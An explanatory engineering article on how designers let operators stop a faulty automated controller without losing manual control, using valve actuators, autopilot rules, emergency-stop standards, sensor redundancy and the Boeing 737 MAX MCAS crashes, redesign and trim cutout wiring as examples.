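# Stopping an automated control system without losing the manual controls

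## How a person and an automated system share one actuator

In many machines, a person and an automatic controller can both move the same part. A pilot or an autopilot can move an airliner's control surfaces, a helmsman or a steering computer can turn a ship's rudder, and an operator or a control system can open and shut a valve in a power station. This is usually convenient, but it becomes a design problem when the automatic controller goes wrong. Someone then has to stop the controller and still be able to move the part, and the automatic and manual commands often travel through the same wiring to the same motor. On the Boeing 737 MAX, for instance, one pair of switches cut off both the automatic trim and the pilots' electric trim.

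Suppose an electric motor opens and shuts a valve on a cooling-water pipe. Nuclear Power Training's *Valve Actuators*, a web copy of a US Department of Energy handbook, describes the usual construction, in which a fast, reversible motor turns the valve stem through gears that reduce speed and increase turning force, and limit switches stop the motor when the valve is fully open or fully closed. In this example, a relay, a switch that a small current can close, connects the motor to its power supply. Either a controller or a hand switch on a panel can close the relay. The controller reads a pressure sensor and computes how far open the valve should be. If neither the controller nor the hand switch works, someone can engage a handwheel and turn it.

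The controller is the *automated layer*, a term for any controller, programmed or learned, that sends commands to something the operator can also command. The motor is the *actuator*, the device that does the moving. The *manual path* is everything between the operator's hand and the actuator or the moving part, including wires and software. This valve has two manual paths, an electrical one through the hand switch and the motor, and a mechanical one through the handwheel. The layer's *authority* is how far and how fast the designer lets it drive the valve. A layer that can only move the valve slowly between 40 and 60 percent open leaves the operator time to notice a mistake, while one with full authority may shut off the water before the operator notices.

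### Override, disconnect and cutout

People use these words loosely, and the differences matter when something is going wrong.

An *override* is an operator's command that takes priority over the automated layer while that layer stays switched on. If the hand switch has priority at the relay, holding it at "close" closes the valve whatever the layer commands. When the operator lets go, the layer is still running on the same bad sensor reading, so the valve opens again. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires this kind of override on machines that lift people. The controls inside the carrier must take priority over any other controls for the same movement, except the emergency stop.

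A *disconnect* switches the automated layer off, so it issues no commands until someone engages it again. This is better than having to hold a switch for an hour, but if the layer's own software handles the "off" button, the fault that caused a false command may also stop the button from working.

A *cutout* breaks a command line or a power supply so that commands no longer reach the actuator, even if the automated layer keeps sending them. Valve makers build something close to this into the actuator housing. The *IQT3 manual* describes a red selector that enables either local or remote control and that the operator can padlock in position. Emerson's *Operation and Maintenance Manual* (2019) describes a similar knob with an "off" position between the two. On Emerson's valve, "remote" covers the plant's control panel as well as its computers, so turning the knob to "local" presumably cuts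 off manual control from the control room along with the automation.

Aviation rules treat override and disconnect as separate requirements. For airliners, eCFR's *Flight guidance system*, a section of the US federal regulations, requires a quick disengagement control on each pilot's control wheel. A separate paragraph prohibits the autopilot from creating a hazard when the crew applies an override force to the controls, and another requires the manufacturer to assess what happens if the autopilot fails to disengage on command. The helicopter rule, *Automatic pilot and flight guidance system* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires that one pilot be able to overpower the system and that each pilot have a way to disengage it or any malfunctioning component.

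Autopilots need both a manual override and a disconnect because pilots use both, sometimes at once. AIN's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006) recounts an incident in which a pilot began pulling on the control column and disconnected the autopilot. The aircraft immediately went into a 2.3-g pitch upset and several more oscillations, and four people in the cabin were hurt. The pilot was probably pulling against the autopilot's motor, so when the motor let go, the whole pull reached the control surface at once. Airlines teach that only one pilot, human or automatic, should fly at a time, but AIN reports that pilots tried to overpower the autopilot in every case that accident investigators and human-factors researchers had studied. Designers therefore can't rely on training alone to stop crews from doing this under stress.

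Dynon (2014), an autopilot maker, presents overpowering the autopilot as a feature rather than a mistake, because a pilot who suddenly spots conflicting traffic can shove the stick without hunting for a button. The pilot can also cut power to the autopilot's servos (its small motors) with a dedicated switch or a circuit breaker. Dynon is describing its own product, but the design does provide both an override and a cutout.

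### Three places to cut

In the valve, information runs one way, from the sensor to the automated layer, then to the relay, and then to the motor as current. An engineer can put a cutout at the layer's sensor input, in its command line, or in the motor's power supply ahead of the relay. Whether a cutout works depends on the fault, which the operator may not know because all they can see is a valve moving when it shouldn't.

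Three possible faults are a false "open" command from the layer, a hand switch stuck at "open", and relay contacts that weld together and keep current flowing to the motor without any command.

| Where the cut is | False command from the layer | Hand switch stuck at "open" | Motor relay welded closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer's sensor input | Stops it only if the sensor was the cause. Operator keeps hand switch, motor and handwheel. | Does not stop it. The motor runs on, and the operator has no working control. | Does not stop it. The motor runs on, and the operator has no working control. |
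| Layer's command line | Stops it. Operator keeps hand switch, motor and handwheel. | Does not stop it. The motor runs on, and the operator has no working control. | Does not stop it. The motor runs on, and the operator has no working control. |
| Motor's power supply | Stops it. Operator keeps the handwheel only. | Stops it. Operator keeps the handwheel only. |

Removing the motor's power, the bottom row, is the only method that works in every column, because everything that drives this valve electrically needs that power. It also takes the most away from the operator, whose hand switch needs the same power. If the only fault was a false command, the operator has lost the use of a working motor to stop it.

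Cutting the sensor input is the gentlest and least dependable way to stop the automated layer. Even when a bad reading is causing the problem, the cut helps only if the designer made the layer stop when it loses the signal. If the software treats a dead wire as zero pressure, the layer may drive the valve harder than before.

Moving the valve stem takes the same work whether a motor or a person does it, but a person takes longer. For example, if a one-kilowatt motor shuts the valve in a minute, a person cranking the handwheel at a steady 100 watts needs about ten minutes. That is too slow for a valve that must close within two minutes.

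AUMA's *Manual operation*, from a valve-actuator maker's instructions, tells the operator to engage the handwheel only when the motor is stopped, and warns of damage otherwise. It also notes that the handwheel disengages automatically when the motor starts. If a relay has welded shut, the operator therefore has to cut the power before using the handwheel.

Some actuators let the operator cut off the automated system at a fourth point, between the motor and the valve. The *IQT3 manual* describes a lever that, when locked in "hand", prevents electrical operation from moving the valve. Locking it would deal with all three faults while the motor still has power, but the operator would still have to turn the same slow wheel.

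Dynon's autopilot avoids the trade-off. The pilot's stick moves the aircraft's controls directly, with the servos attached alongside, so cutting the servos' power disables only the autopilot. The loss of manual control in the bottom row of the table occurs because the manual path runs through the shared motor. Where a designer can't avoid that, fitting two cutouts helps: one in the layer's command line, to try first, and one in the power supply. The drawback is that an operator in a hurry has to choose between them.

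### Why a press can have one red button

In factories, a person must be able to decide to press the emergency stop without considering the consequences. *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015), the international standard for emergency stops, makes this a design requirement. It also requires that a single human action start the stop. The function must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, without impairing other protection such as the release of trapped people. It must stop the hazardous movement without creating new hazards or needing further intervention. The stop must hold until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine.

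How the machine comes to a halt is the business of another standard with nearly the same name, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), usually known by its number, IEC 60204-1. It has three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* gives in short form:

- Category 0 stops the machine by removing power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop under power and then removes the power.
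- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

JVL's *Emergency stop considerations*, from a motor manual, restates the rule that an emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, chosen by risk assessment. Both categories end by removing power from the dangerous motion. Category 2 is for non-emergency stops. The European Union's regulation has a matching "operational stop", which keeps the actuators energised provided the machine monitors and maintains the stopped state.

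This makes sense for a metal press or a robot arm because the machine is safe at rest, though stopping it still takes care. In a category 0 stop the motor coasts, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the zone of operation until it has stopped. An arm holding a load needs a brake that clamps when the power goes, since the European Union requires that no moving part or held piece fall. Once the arm has stopped and the brake is on, nobody needs to steer it. At worst, pressing the button needlessly spoils a workpiece and wastes an hour, so people can press it without deliberating first.

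An aircraft in flight has no such resting state. If its controls lose all power, it keeps moving at several hundred kilometres an hour and needs control more than before. A ship is slower, but a large one travels a long distance after its engine stops and needs its rudder throughout. The machinery rules allow for cases where an emergency stop is unsuitable. ISO exempts machines where it would not reduce the risk, and the European Union specifies one ground for the exemption, that the device would not enable the special measures the risk requires. The drafters were probably not thinking of aircraft, but their reasoning applies because the special measure a pilot must take is to fly the aeroplane.

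The airliner rule therefore works differently, letting the pilot disconnect only the autopilot, with a thumb, while holding the control wheel. eCFR also limits how much the handover may disturb the flight. In normal conditions the disturbance must be minor, well within the crew's abilities. In rare or abnormal conditions it may be significant, possibly causing non-fatal injuries, but recovery must not demand exceptional skill or strength. Each pilot must also get a visual and an audible warning that the autopilot is off. Preventing a jump in output during the handover is a separate design task, which is unnecessary for a press that is about to stop.

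The valve is an intermediate case. It is safe at rest if the water flow is safe at the position where it stopped, which depends on the plant and can't be determined by inspecting the valve.

### One sensor, two sensors, and what they have in common

A good cutout matters less if the layer seldom sends a false command. In the example, one bad pressure reading is enough to move the valve. That makes the sensor a *single-point failure*, meaning that one fault in it produces the dangerous outcome by itself. The obvious remedy is to add a second sensor and have the layer act only if both agree. The figures that follow are illustrative.

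If a sensor gives a false trigger once in 100,000 hours, the chance in any given hour is 10⁻⁵. If two sensors fail independently, the chance that both do so in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion. Across a thousand valves running around the clock, a single-sensor design produces a false trigger about every four days, and a two-sensor design produces one about every 1,100 years.

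That number is too optimistic because it assumes the two sensors fail independently. They may come from the same factory, sit in the same frozen pipe, or have been set by the same technician using the same inaccurate gauge. A *common-cause failure* occurs when one cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail together. Such failures matter because they can undo the effect of redundancy, as Rausand and Lundteigen explain in their university lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*.

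Engineers often model this with a single number, beta, the share of failures that hit both channels at once. exida's *Frequently Asked Question*, from a functional-safety firm, splits a failure rate λ into an independent part, (1 − beta) × λ, and a common part, beta × λ. With beta at 5 percent the sum for the valve is:

- both sensors fail separately in the same hour: (0.95 × 10⁻⁵)² ≈ 0.9 × 10⁻¹⁰
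- one cause takes both: 0.05 × 10⁻⁵ = 5 × 10⁻⁷

The total is 5 in 10 million, and practically all of it comes from the second line, which is more than 5,000 times the first. The second sensor makes false triggers 20 times rarer instead of 100,000 times rarer, so the thousand valves now produce one about every twelve weeks. Adding a third sensor of the same make, exposed to the same cause, would barely reduce the total. Reducing beta from 5 to 1 percent, for example by using a different kind of sensor in a different part of the pipe, would cut it by a factor of five.

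Comparing sensors has a second drawback. If the layer needs both to agree, a failure of either one disables the automatic function. This happens about twice as often as with a single sensor (2 × 0.95 + 0.05 = 1.95, counting shared failures once). exida's formulas give the same ratio for a function that stands idle until needed, where a failure stays hidden until the next test. The formulas also allow a comparison with an arrangement in which either sensor alone can trigger the function. The table assumes a yearly test and the same rate of 1 in 100,000 hours for a sensor that fails to respond.

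| Arrangement (illustrative, beta = 5%) | False triggers per hour | Chance the function is missing when needed |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.4% |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.5% |
| Two sensors, either is enough | 1.95 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.45% |

No row is best in both columns. The third row is the sensible choice for the guard on a press, where a false trigger only stops the machine. The second row looks better for a layer that drives a valve or a control surface, where a false trigger is itself the accident. Losing the function twice as often is tolerable there so long as the operator can take over by hand, which they can't do if the cutout that disables a faulty layer also disables the motor they need.

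Like the sensors, the hand controls may be less independent than they seem. The valve's hand switch and the automated layer act through the same relay, so a welded contact defeats both. The handwheel is a safer backup, but how much safer depends on the make. In the design that Nuclear Power Training describes, the handwheel and the motor share a gear train, so a jammed gear could stop both. Rotork's *CK Manual Operation* advertises a handwheel with its own drive train, which still turns the valve when the motor's has seized, though a bent valve stem would stop that handwheel too.

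## The Boeing 737 MAX: automatic trim driven by one sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle airliner that entered service in 2017. Two of them crashed within five months, killing 346 people: Lion Air flight 610 off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. In each crash, one faulty sensor was enough to trigger the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), an automated layer in the flight control computers' software, which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

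Two parts of the tail control an airliner's pitch. The elevator is a hinged flap that moves when a pilot pushes or pulls the control column. The stabilizer is the whole horizontal tail in front of it, and an electric motor tilts it slowly. Its setting, the stabilizer trim, determines the aircraft's pitch when nobody is pushing or pulling the column. Pilots adjust the trim with thumb switches until the force on the column disappears. If the stabilizer is tilted too far nose-down, a pilot can hold the nose up by pulling, but the stabilizer is the bigger surface, and past a certain tilt even full elevator is not enough. MCAS tilted the stabilizer using the same motor that the thumb switches control.

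### Why Boeing added MCAS

The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. This made the control column feel too light near a stall and in hard turns, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's review of the aircraft (FAA, 2020). US rules require the pull on the column to grow as the angle of attack grows, which makes it harder for a pilot to drift into a stall without noticing. Boeing chose to restore the missing force with software called MCAS, which tilts the stabilizer nose-down when the angle of attack is high, so the pilot has to pull harder to hold the same angle.

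An airliner in normal flight never gets that close to a stall, so MCAS should stay inactive on nearly every flight. Over the life of a fleet, a wrong sensor reading may well trigger a system like this more often than a real near-stall does, so its designer should worry most about false commands.

### The original logic

The version that Boeing first certified worked as follows.

1. MCAS was available only when the autopilot was off and the flaps, the panels that extend from the wings for take-off and landing, were fully retracted.
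2. It took the angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two AOA sensors. Each sensor is a small vane on the side of the nose that turns with the airflow.
3. If the reading passed a threshold, which varied with airspeed, MCAS ran the trim motor nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second.
4. The size of the movement depended on the airspeed and the angle. At low speed, where the tail has less effect, it could reach 2.5 degrees, which takes a little over nine seconds. At high speed it was smaller.
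5. When the angle fell well below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer back and was ready to act again.
6. If a pilot pressed the electric trim switch, the pilot's command took priority. When the pilot let go, MCAS reset, and five seconds later it issued a new nose-down command if the reading was still high.

The reset does little harm when the sensor works, because lowering the nose also lowers the reading. If the sensor is stuck at a high value, the cycle does not end on its own. Pilots could override MCAS with the trim switch, but MCAS started again each time they released the switch. Pulling back on the column, which interrupts nose-down automatic trim on earlier 737s, did not interrupt MCAS. The cutout switches could end the cycle, but they also disabled the pilots' electric trim.

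Boeing had limited how far each command could move the stabilizer, but had set no limit on the total movement from repeated commands. Each command moved the stabilizer by the full amount from its current position.

### Lion Air 610

Lion Air's aircraft had shown faults for three days before it crashed. On 26 October 2018, on a flight from Tianjin in China, fault flags for speed and altitude appeared on the captain's display. They reappeared, and on 28 October mechanics in Denpasar replaced the left AOA sensor. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee, the replacement sensor had an error of 21 degrees.

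The sensor was second-hand. Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, had miscalibrated it while refurbishing it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), and the FAA revoked the shop's certificate. A test after installation should still have exposed the error, since KNKT confirmed that Boeing's test procedure catches a miscalibrated sensor. An engineer showed investigators photographs of a flight display as evidence that he had done the test. They could not confirm that he had taken the photographs in that aircraft and clearly suspected that he had not, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 Max design, certification* (2019).

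The captain's stick shaker, a motor that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, ran throughout the next crew's flight from Denpasar to Jakarta. MCAS lowered the nose repeatedly until the crew moved the stabilizer trim switches to cutout, and they landed safely. They reported several faults but did not mention the stick shaker or that they had used the cutout switches. Boeing had intended every MAX to show an "AOA DISAGREE" message when the two sensors differed, but because of a software error the message worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge, and it did not work on Lion Air's aircraft. KNKT found that only the maintenance tasks for a sensor disagreement would have fixed the faults the crew reported.

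Flight 610 left Jakarta at about 6.20 the next morning with 189 people aboard. The stick shaker started as the nose wheel lifted. Within seconds the captain's display showed 164 knots and the first officer's 173, and half a minute later the displayed altitudes differed by 230 feet. The captain called for the memory items for unreliable airspeed, the steps pilots know by heart, but the first officer did not respond.

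About two minutes after take-off the flaps were fully retracted, which made MCAS available. It ran for about ten seconds and moved the trim from 6.1 to 3.8 units. The captain asked for the flaps to be partly extended again, and nose-up trim from the thumb switch raised the trim to 4.7 over five seconds. Meanwhile the aircraft descended at up to 3,570 feet per minute and lost about 600 feet. Extending the flaps stops MCAS, but the crew had no way of knowing that because neither the flight manual nor their training covered the system.

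One trim unit is about one degree of stabilizer movement, and lower numbers mean more nose-down trim. MCAS first lowered the trim by 2.3 units. The pilot then held the switch for five seconds and raised it by 0.9, leaving it 1.4 units lower than before. The table shows what would have happened if every later MCAS activation and pilot response had changed the trim by the same amounts.

| MCAS command | Trim before | After MCAS | After five seconds of pilot trim |
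|---|---|---|---|
| First (recorded) | 6.1 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Second (projected) | 4.7 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Third (projected) | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Fourth (projected) | 1.9 | 0, the end of the scale | |

Each exchange takes about 20 seconds, including the five-second wait, so the stabilizer would reach the end of the scale a little over a minute after the first command. In the projection, it is 3.7 units from its starting point after the second command and 5.1 after the third. The FAA later found that a pilot can hold the aircraft with the column alone after one full command, but concluded that several commands together produced an error that the crews could not counter with the elevator.

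A pilot could in principle counter each MCAS command. At the rate recorded in that first exchange, undoing a full command meant holding the switch for about 13 seconds, longer than MCAS took to make it, and repeating this after each new command. The captain did something close to this for several minutes. After the crew retracted the flaps again, MCAS resumed, and over the whole flight it commanded nose-down trim more than 20 times. Shortly before the crash, the captain handed control to the first officer, who trimmed in shorter bursts. The aircraft hit the sea about 11 minutes after take-off.

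The FAA reviewed the recorder data that November and concluded from the flight to Jakarta that an average crew with no prior knowledge could handle the failure using existing procedures. This was a generous conclusion, because one of the two crews that had faced the fault had crashed. The FAA ordered crews to use a revised procedure for a runaway stabilizer and left the MAX in service. It grounded the MAX four months later, three days after the second crash.

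### Why the Ethiopian sensor failed

On Ethiopian 302, the left angle-of-attack (AOA) sensor began giving false readings shortly after take-off, and investigators still disagree about why. In its final report of December 2022, the Ethiopian accident bureau attributed the failure to electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor's vane and broken it off.

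The NTSB's account fits an explanation the FAA gave two years earlier. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), which set the terms for the MAX's return, states that the sensor's electrical circuit was unaffected in both accidents. It also explains that when a vane breaks off, a counterweight inside the sensor falls and produces a high reading. The disagreement matters for other aircraft from the same production line, which could share an electrical fault but not a bird strike. It matters less for MCAS, which would have lowered the nose in response to one high reading whatever its cause.

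### The redesign

The FAA approved new flight control software in November 2020, after more than 60,000 hours of work by its staff. The software still contains MCAS because the MAX needs the extra column force to meet the rules, but each flight control computer now receives both AOA readings.

The split-vane monitor compares the two angle-of-attack sensors once the flaps are up. If their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software switches off MCAS for the rest of the flight, along with the related Speed Trim function, which adjusts the stabilizer as airspeed changes. A "SPEED TRIM FAIL" light comes on, and mechanics must repair the fault before the next flight. The monitor would have detected Lion Air's 21-degree error. A much lower limit would risk needless shutdowns, because the sensors have manufacturing tolerances and the airflow on the two sides of the nose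 differs briefly in normal flight.

Errors smaller than 5.5 degrees get through, and Boeing added middle-value selection to deal with some of them. The software takes three numbers, the two current readings and its own previous result, then discards the highest and the lowest. Suppose the left sensor reads a steady 3 degrees while a fault makes the right one flicker between 1 and 5. The calculation starts from zero:

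- 0, 3 and 1 give 1
- 1, 3 and 5 give 3
- 3, 3 and 1 give 3

From then on the result stays at 3, and the flicker has no effect. The method also gives some protection against a constant error. If one sensor reads four degrees too high, the result follows the lower, correct sensor as the angle rises, so MCAS does not start early, but it does start late if one sensor reads four degrees too low. After a member of the public raised the problem of a constant offset, the FAA replied that it had tested offsets of up to 5.5 degrees and found the design safe.

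The most important change may be that MCAS now acts only once for each high-AOA event. To activate it, the AOA reading must rise from below the threshold to above it while the flaps are up and a pilot is flying by hand, so a sensor that has read too high since take-off no longer activates it. MCAS pauses while the pilot uses the trim switch. When the pilot releases the switch, MCAS may complete the original command if the angle is still increasing, but the total cannot exceed 2.5 degrees. It cannot act again until the angle has fallen well below the threshold.

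Boeing also capped how far repeated commands can move the stabilizer in total. The software compares the stabilizer's current position with its position at the first activation. If the difference reaches a set limit, MCAS and Speed Trim stop for the rest of the flight. At that limit, the pilots still have enough elevator control to fly level with the column alone, without using the trim switches or the cutout. Given the other changes, the FAA does not expect the limit ever to be reached.

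Comparing sensors does not catch a computer that issues a wrong command from good data. In a review of the whole system, Boeing and the FAA found that an unlikely fault, for example in a single chip, could make a flight control computer cause a stabilizer runaway, and that safety then depended on how fast the pilots reacted. Boeing added a monitor across the two flight control computers. The standby computer calculates its own trim command from the same data as the active computer and compares the two commands. If they disagree for a total of one second, the standby computer takes over and blocks the other's trim commands. A self-test checks the blocking switches at power-up and after every landing.

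The review also found that wires that arm the trim motor ran too close to the wires that control it. The FAA was concerned that a single short circuit could affect both. Boeing rerouted the arming wires in 12 places.

MCAS shuts down when the two sensors disagree but, oddly, still keeps running if one sensor's electrical circuit breaks. The aircraft's air data unit detects the fault and stops marking that sensor's reading as valid, which leaves the flight control computers with only one reading and nothing to compare it with. The British Airline Pilots Association (BALPA) and the Turkish aviation authority were among those who asked the FAA to change this. The FAA answered that a second, undetected failure on the same flight is extremely improbable and would in any case cause only one activation, which the pilots could control. The argument about a single activation is stronger, because it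 holds even if the two failures are not independent.

### Two sensors or three

BALPA and the families of those killed on flight 302 wanted a third angle-of-attack value. They argued that when two readings disagree, the software has to stop working because it can't determine which is wrong, but with three it can discard the outlier and continue. Some commenters on the FAA's proposal suggested a "synthetic" value, calculated from other data, instead of another vane exposed to birds and weather.

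The FAA replied that MCAS does not need to keep working after a failure. A system must keep working after any single fault if the aircraft can't fly and land safely without it. Otherwise, the manufacturer may let it switch off. The FAA had found through analysis, simulation and flight tests that the MAX can fly and land safely with MCAS off. The control column is then lighter than it should be at a high angle of attack, but the pilot can still push it forward to lower the nose.

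This is consistent with the FAA's statement that the MAX would not meet the rules without MCAS. Under the rules, an airliner must have the full column force when everything is working, but after a failure it must be able to continue safely and land. The FAA compared this with a twin-engine aircraft, which needs both engines to meet all the rules but must be able to land on one.

On MCAS itself, the FAA has the stronger argument. A third sensor would keep MCAS available in the rare case where a sensor fails and a pilot gets close to a stall on the same flight. Switching MCAS off does little harm, and the worst fault of the original design was that it kept operating. Others proposed that each computer keep a single sensor and that the pilots choose between the computers. The FAA rejected this because it would again allow one bad sensor to trigger MCAS and would add to the pilots' work.

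The FAA's answer addresses the problems the crews faced less well, because AOA readings also feed the stick shaker and the calculations of airspeed and altitude. On Lion Air 610, the captain's control column was shaking and his airspeed reading was wrong before MCAS had moved anything. Switching MCAS off would have fixed neither problem. Two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which reading is correct. A third source could settle that, so there is good reason to want one even if MCAS never uses it.

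Under pressure from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, Boeing agreed during the grounding to develop a third source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false warnings, according to Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX*. The agency let the MAX fly again in January 2021 on the understanding that Boeing would introduce both on the 737-10, the largest model, and then fit them to aircraft already in service.

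### Enhanced AOA and the stall-warning switch

Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five software monitors that check each vane against how a healthy vane behaves at particular moments of a flight. This system does not closely resemble a third sensor. At liftoff, a vane should swing briefly to a high value, then settle near zero once the aircraft has gathered speed. A vane struck by a bird can jump to a very high value and lose the electric current that keeps it free of ice.

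When a vane fails one of these checks, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value so the error doesn't spread to other systems. The pilots see an "AOA FAIL" message that names the left or right side, so they no longer have to work through a long checklist to find out which vane is wrong.

This does much of what a third value would have done, because it identifies the bad sensor. Lion Air's replacement sensor, which had a 21-degree error, should have failed the check for a value near zero soon after take-off. After such a failure, MCAS would keep running on the remaining vane if the flight control computers treat a blocked vane as they treat a broken circuit, but Boeing does not say explicitly whether they do.

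Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the 737 NG and the MAX and report that the monitors would have caught every AOA sensor failure they found. This is encouraging, but Boeing was testing its own product. Past failures also can't show how the monitors would handle a kind of failure that hasn't happened yet, and Boeing gives no figure for how often the monitors would reject a healthy vane.

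The other addition is a switch that a pilot pulls to turn off the stick shaker. Boeing describes it as a backup in case an error gets past the monitors. The switch does not affect the flight controls, so a pilot who pulls it by mistake loses the warning of a real stall but can still steer the aircraft. Canada's regulator had asked for the switch because the constant noise and shaking made it harder to fly safely.

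Until Boeing fits the switch, the only way to silence the shaker is to pull a circuit breaker. Aviation Week reports that the European and Canadian authorities accepted this procedure. The FAA did not, because a pilot looking for the breaker is not watching the aircraft. Both positions are reasonable, since a false stall warning that lasts for a whole flight is also dangerous.

### The 2022 law and the fleet deadlines

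Congress made the upgrades compulsory in the United States as part of a deal on crew alerting systems. A 2020 law barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after 27 December 2022 unless they had a modern alerting system, which gives pilots specific cues and guidance instead of separate lights and sounds. The 737 does not have one, and two MAX models, the small 737-7 and the 737-10, were still uncertified. In late December 2022 Congress exempted both models and in return required enhanced AOA and a means of shutting off stall and overspeed warnings across the whole MAX fleet.

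The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) sets out two deadlines, both counted from the date the 737-10 is certified. After one year, the FAA may not issue a first airworthiness certificate to any MAX whose design lacks the upgrades. This rule applies to every newly built MAX, including older models. After three years, nobody may operate a MAX without the upgrades. The FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* reminds airlines that Boeing must pay for them.

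For nearly four years, neither limit had a date. The FAA (2026) certified the 737-7 on 3 August 2026, but that did not set either date. It certified the 737-10 on 20 October 2026, nine years after Boeing introduced it at the Paris air show. Boeing expects to deliver the first ones in 2027, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026).

The deadlines therefore fall in October 2027 for new aircraft and October 2029 for those already flying, AVweb reports. The law applies to American operations, but Aviation Week considered wider adoption certain because Europe had already asked for the same changes. Before the certification, Boeing said in *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026) that it would build enhanced AOA into all new MAXs and retrofit the rest. Until an airline retrofits its older MAXs, a single faulty vane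 on one of them will switch MCAS off but can still give the pilots a false stall warning and two conflicting airspeeds.

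## The 737 cutout switches: from separate functions to a shared one

The redesigned software makes it much less likely that a 737 MAX crew will have to stop the automatic trim themselves. If they do, the two switches on the console between the pilots still cut off the pilots' electric trim as well. On the previous model, the 737 NG, a pilot could cut off the automatic trim alone.

One electric motor moves the stabilizer by turning a jackscrew, a long threaded rod that raises or lowers the stabilizer's front edge. Cables connect the mechanism to trim wheels on the console. The wheels spin whenever the stabilizer moves, and a pilot can fold out a handle and crank them. Pilots have four ways to stop trim that they did not ask for:

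- Press the thumb switch on the control wheel. The pilot's command has priority over the computers' command for as long as the thumb stays down.
- Move the control column against the trim. If the stabilizer is running nose-down and a pilot pulls back far enough, the column operates a switch that interrupts the command. This is the column cutout.
- Move the console switches to CUTOUT.
- Grab a trim wheel and hold it.

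Peter Lemme, a former Boeing avionics engineer, describes the history of these controls on his blog, Satcom Guru. Each thumb control has two switches side by side, and both must close before the motor runs. Boeing adopted the pair after a 707 crashed on its way to Brussels in 1961, because a single switch could jam and keep the stabilizer moving. Lemme calculates the chance of both jamming by squaring the chance of one jamming, which assumes that two switches under the same thumb fail independently.

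### Why MCAS had to suspend the column cutout

The column cutout suits a frightened pilot because the pilot doesn't have to decide to use it. When the nose drops, the pilot pulls back on the column, and on earlier 737s a hard enough pull also stopped the trim that was pushing the nose down.

A high angle of attack usually occurs because a pilot is pulling the column back, so the column cutout would have blocked MCAS nearly every time it was needed. According to the FAA, Boeing solved this by having the flight control computer disable the column cutout while MCAS is moving the stabilizer and restore it afterwards.

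With a false sensor reading, the column is in the same place, but the pilot is pulling it because MCAS has lowered the nose. A switch that detects only the column's position can't distinguish the two cases.

Lemme traced the wiring behind this in a later post on Satcom Guru. The MAX's computers have an extra output wire that operates a relay near the column switches. The relay lets the nose-down command bypass the column cutout and selects the motor's faster speed, which the 737 otherwise uses with the flaps extended. Lemme says this tripled the trim rate. Boeing had originally chosen the slower rate on the assumption that a runaway would go uninterrupted for three seconds. In that time, the stabilizer moves 0.8 degrees at MCAS's rate of 0.27 degrees per second, but would move less than 0.3 degrees at a third of that rate.

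Two commenters asked the FAA during its 2020 review to make the column cutout behave as it had on earlier 737s. The FAA refused because this change would prevent MCAS from ever activating. The agency relies on the new monitor that compares the two flight control computers, which also works during the seconds when the column cutout is off. Another commenter asked what would happen if a hardware fault disabled the column cutout during a stabilizer runaway. The FAA answered that this would take two faults at once, that the new software monitors the disabling signal, and that mechanics will check it periodically.

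### Tracing the wires

The NG had two console switches because earlier 737s had two trim actuators, one for the pilots' electric trim and one for the autopilot. Boeing combined the actuators into one on the NG but kept both sets of electrical inputs and a switch for each.

According to Lemme's diagrams, the pilots' circuit on the NG ran from a 28-volt supply through the thumb switches, the column switches and a console switch marked MAIN ELEC, then through a relay and travel limits to the motor. The automatic circuit ran from the flight control computers through the column switches, a console switch marked AUTOPILOT and its own travel limits to a second set of inputs on the motor. A pilot who moved only the AUTOPILOT switch interrupted the computers' commands and could still trim with the thumb switches.

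Boeing renamed the MAX's switches PRI and B/U, for primary and backup, and put them in series on a single 28-volt supply. That supply powers the thumb switches and holds closed the relay that carries power to the motor. If either switch opens, the relay releases, and the motor and thumb switches both lose power. The FAA's account and the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019) agree with this description.

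The AUTOPILOT cutout switch on the 737 NG cut off the automated system's commands to the stabilizer trim motor, while either cutout switch on the MAX cuts the motor's power.

| Model and switch position | Thumb switches | Automatic trim | Trim wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| NG, both normal | Work | Works | Works |
| NG, AUTOPILOT at cutout | Work | Off | Works |
| NG, MAIN ELEC at cutout | Off | Probably off (sources differ) | Works |
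| NG, both at cutout | Off | Off | Works |
| MAX, both normal | Work | Works | Works |
| MAX, PRI or B/U at cutout | Off | Off | Works |
| MAX, both at cutout | Off | Off | Works |

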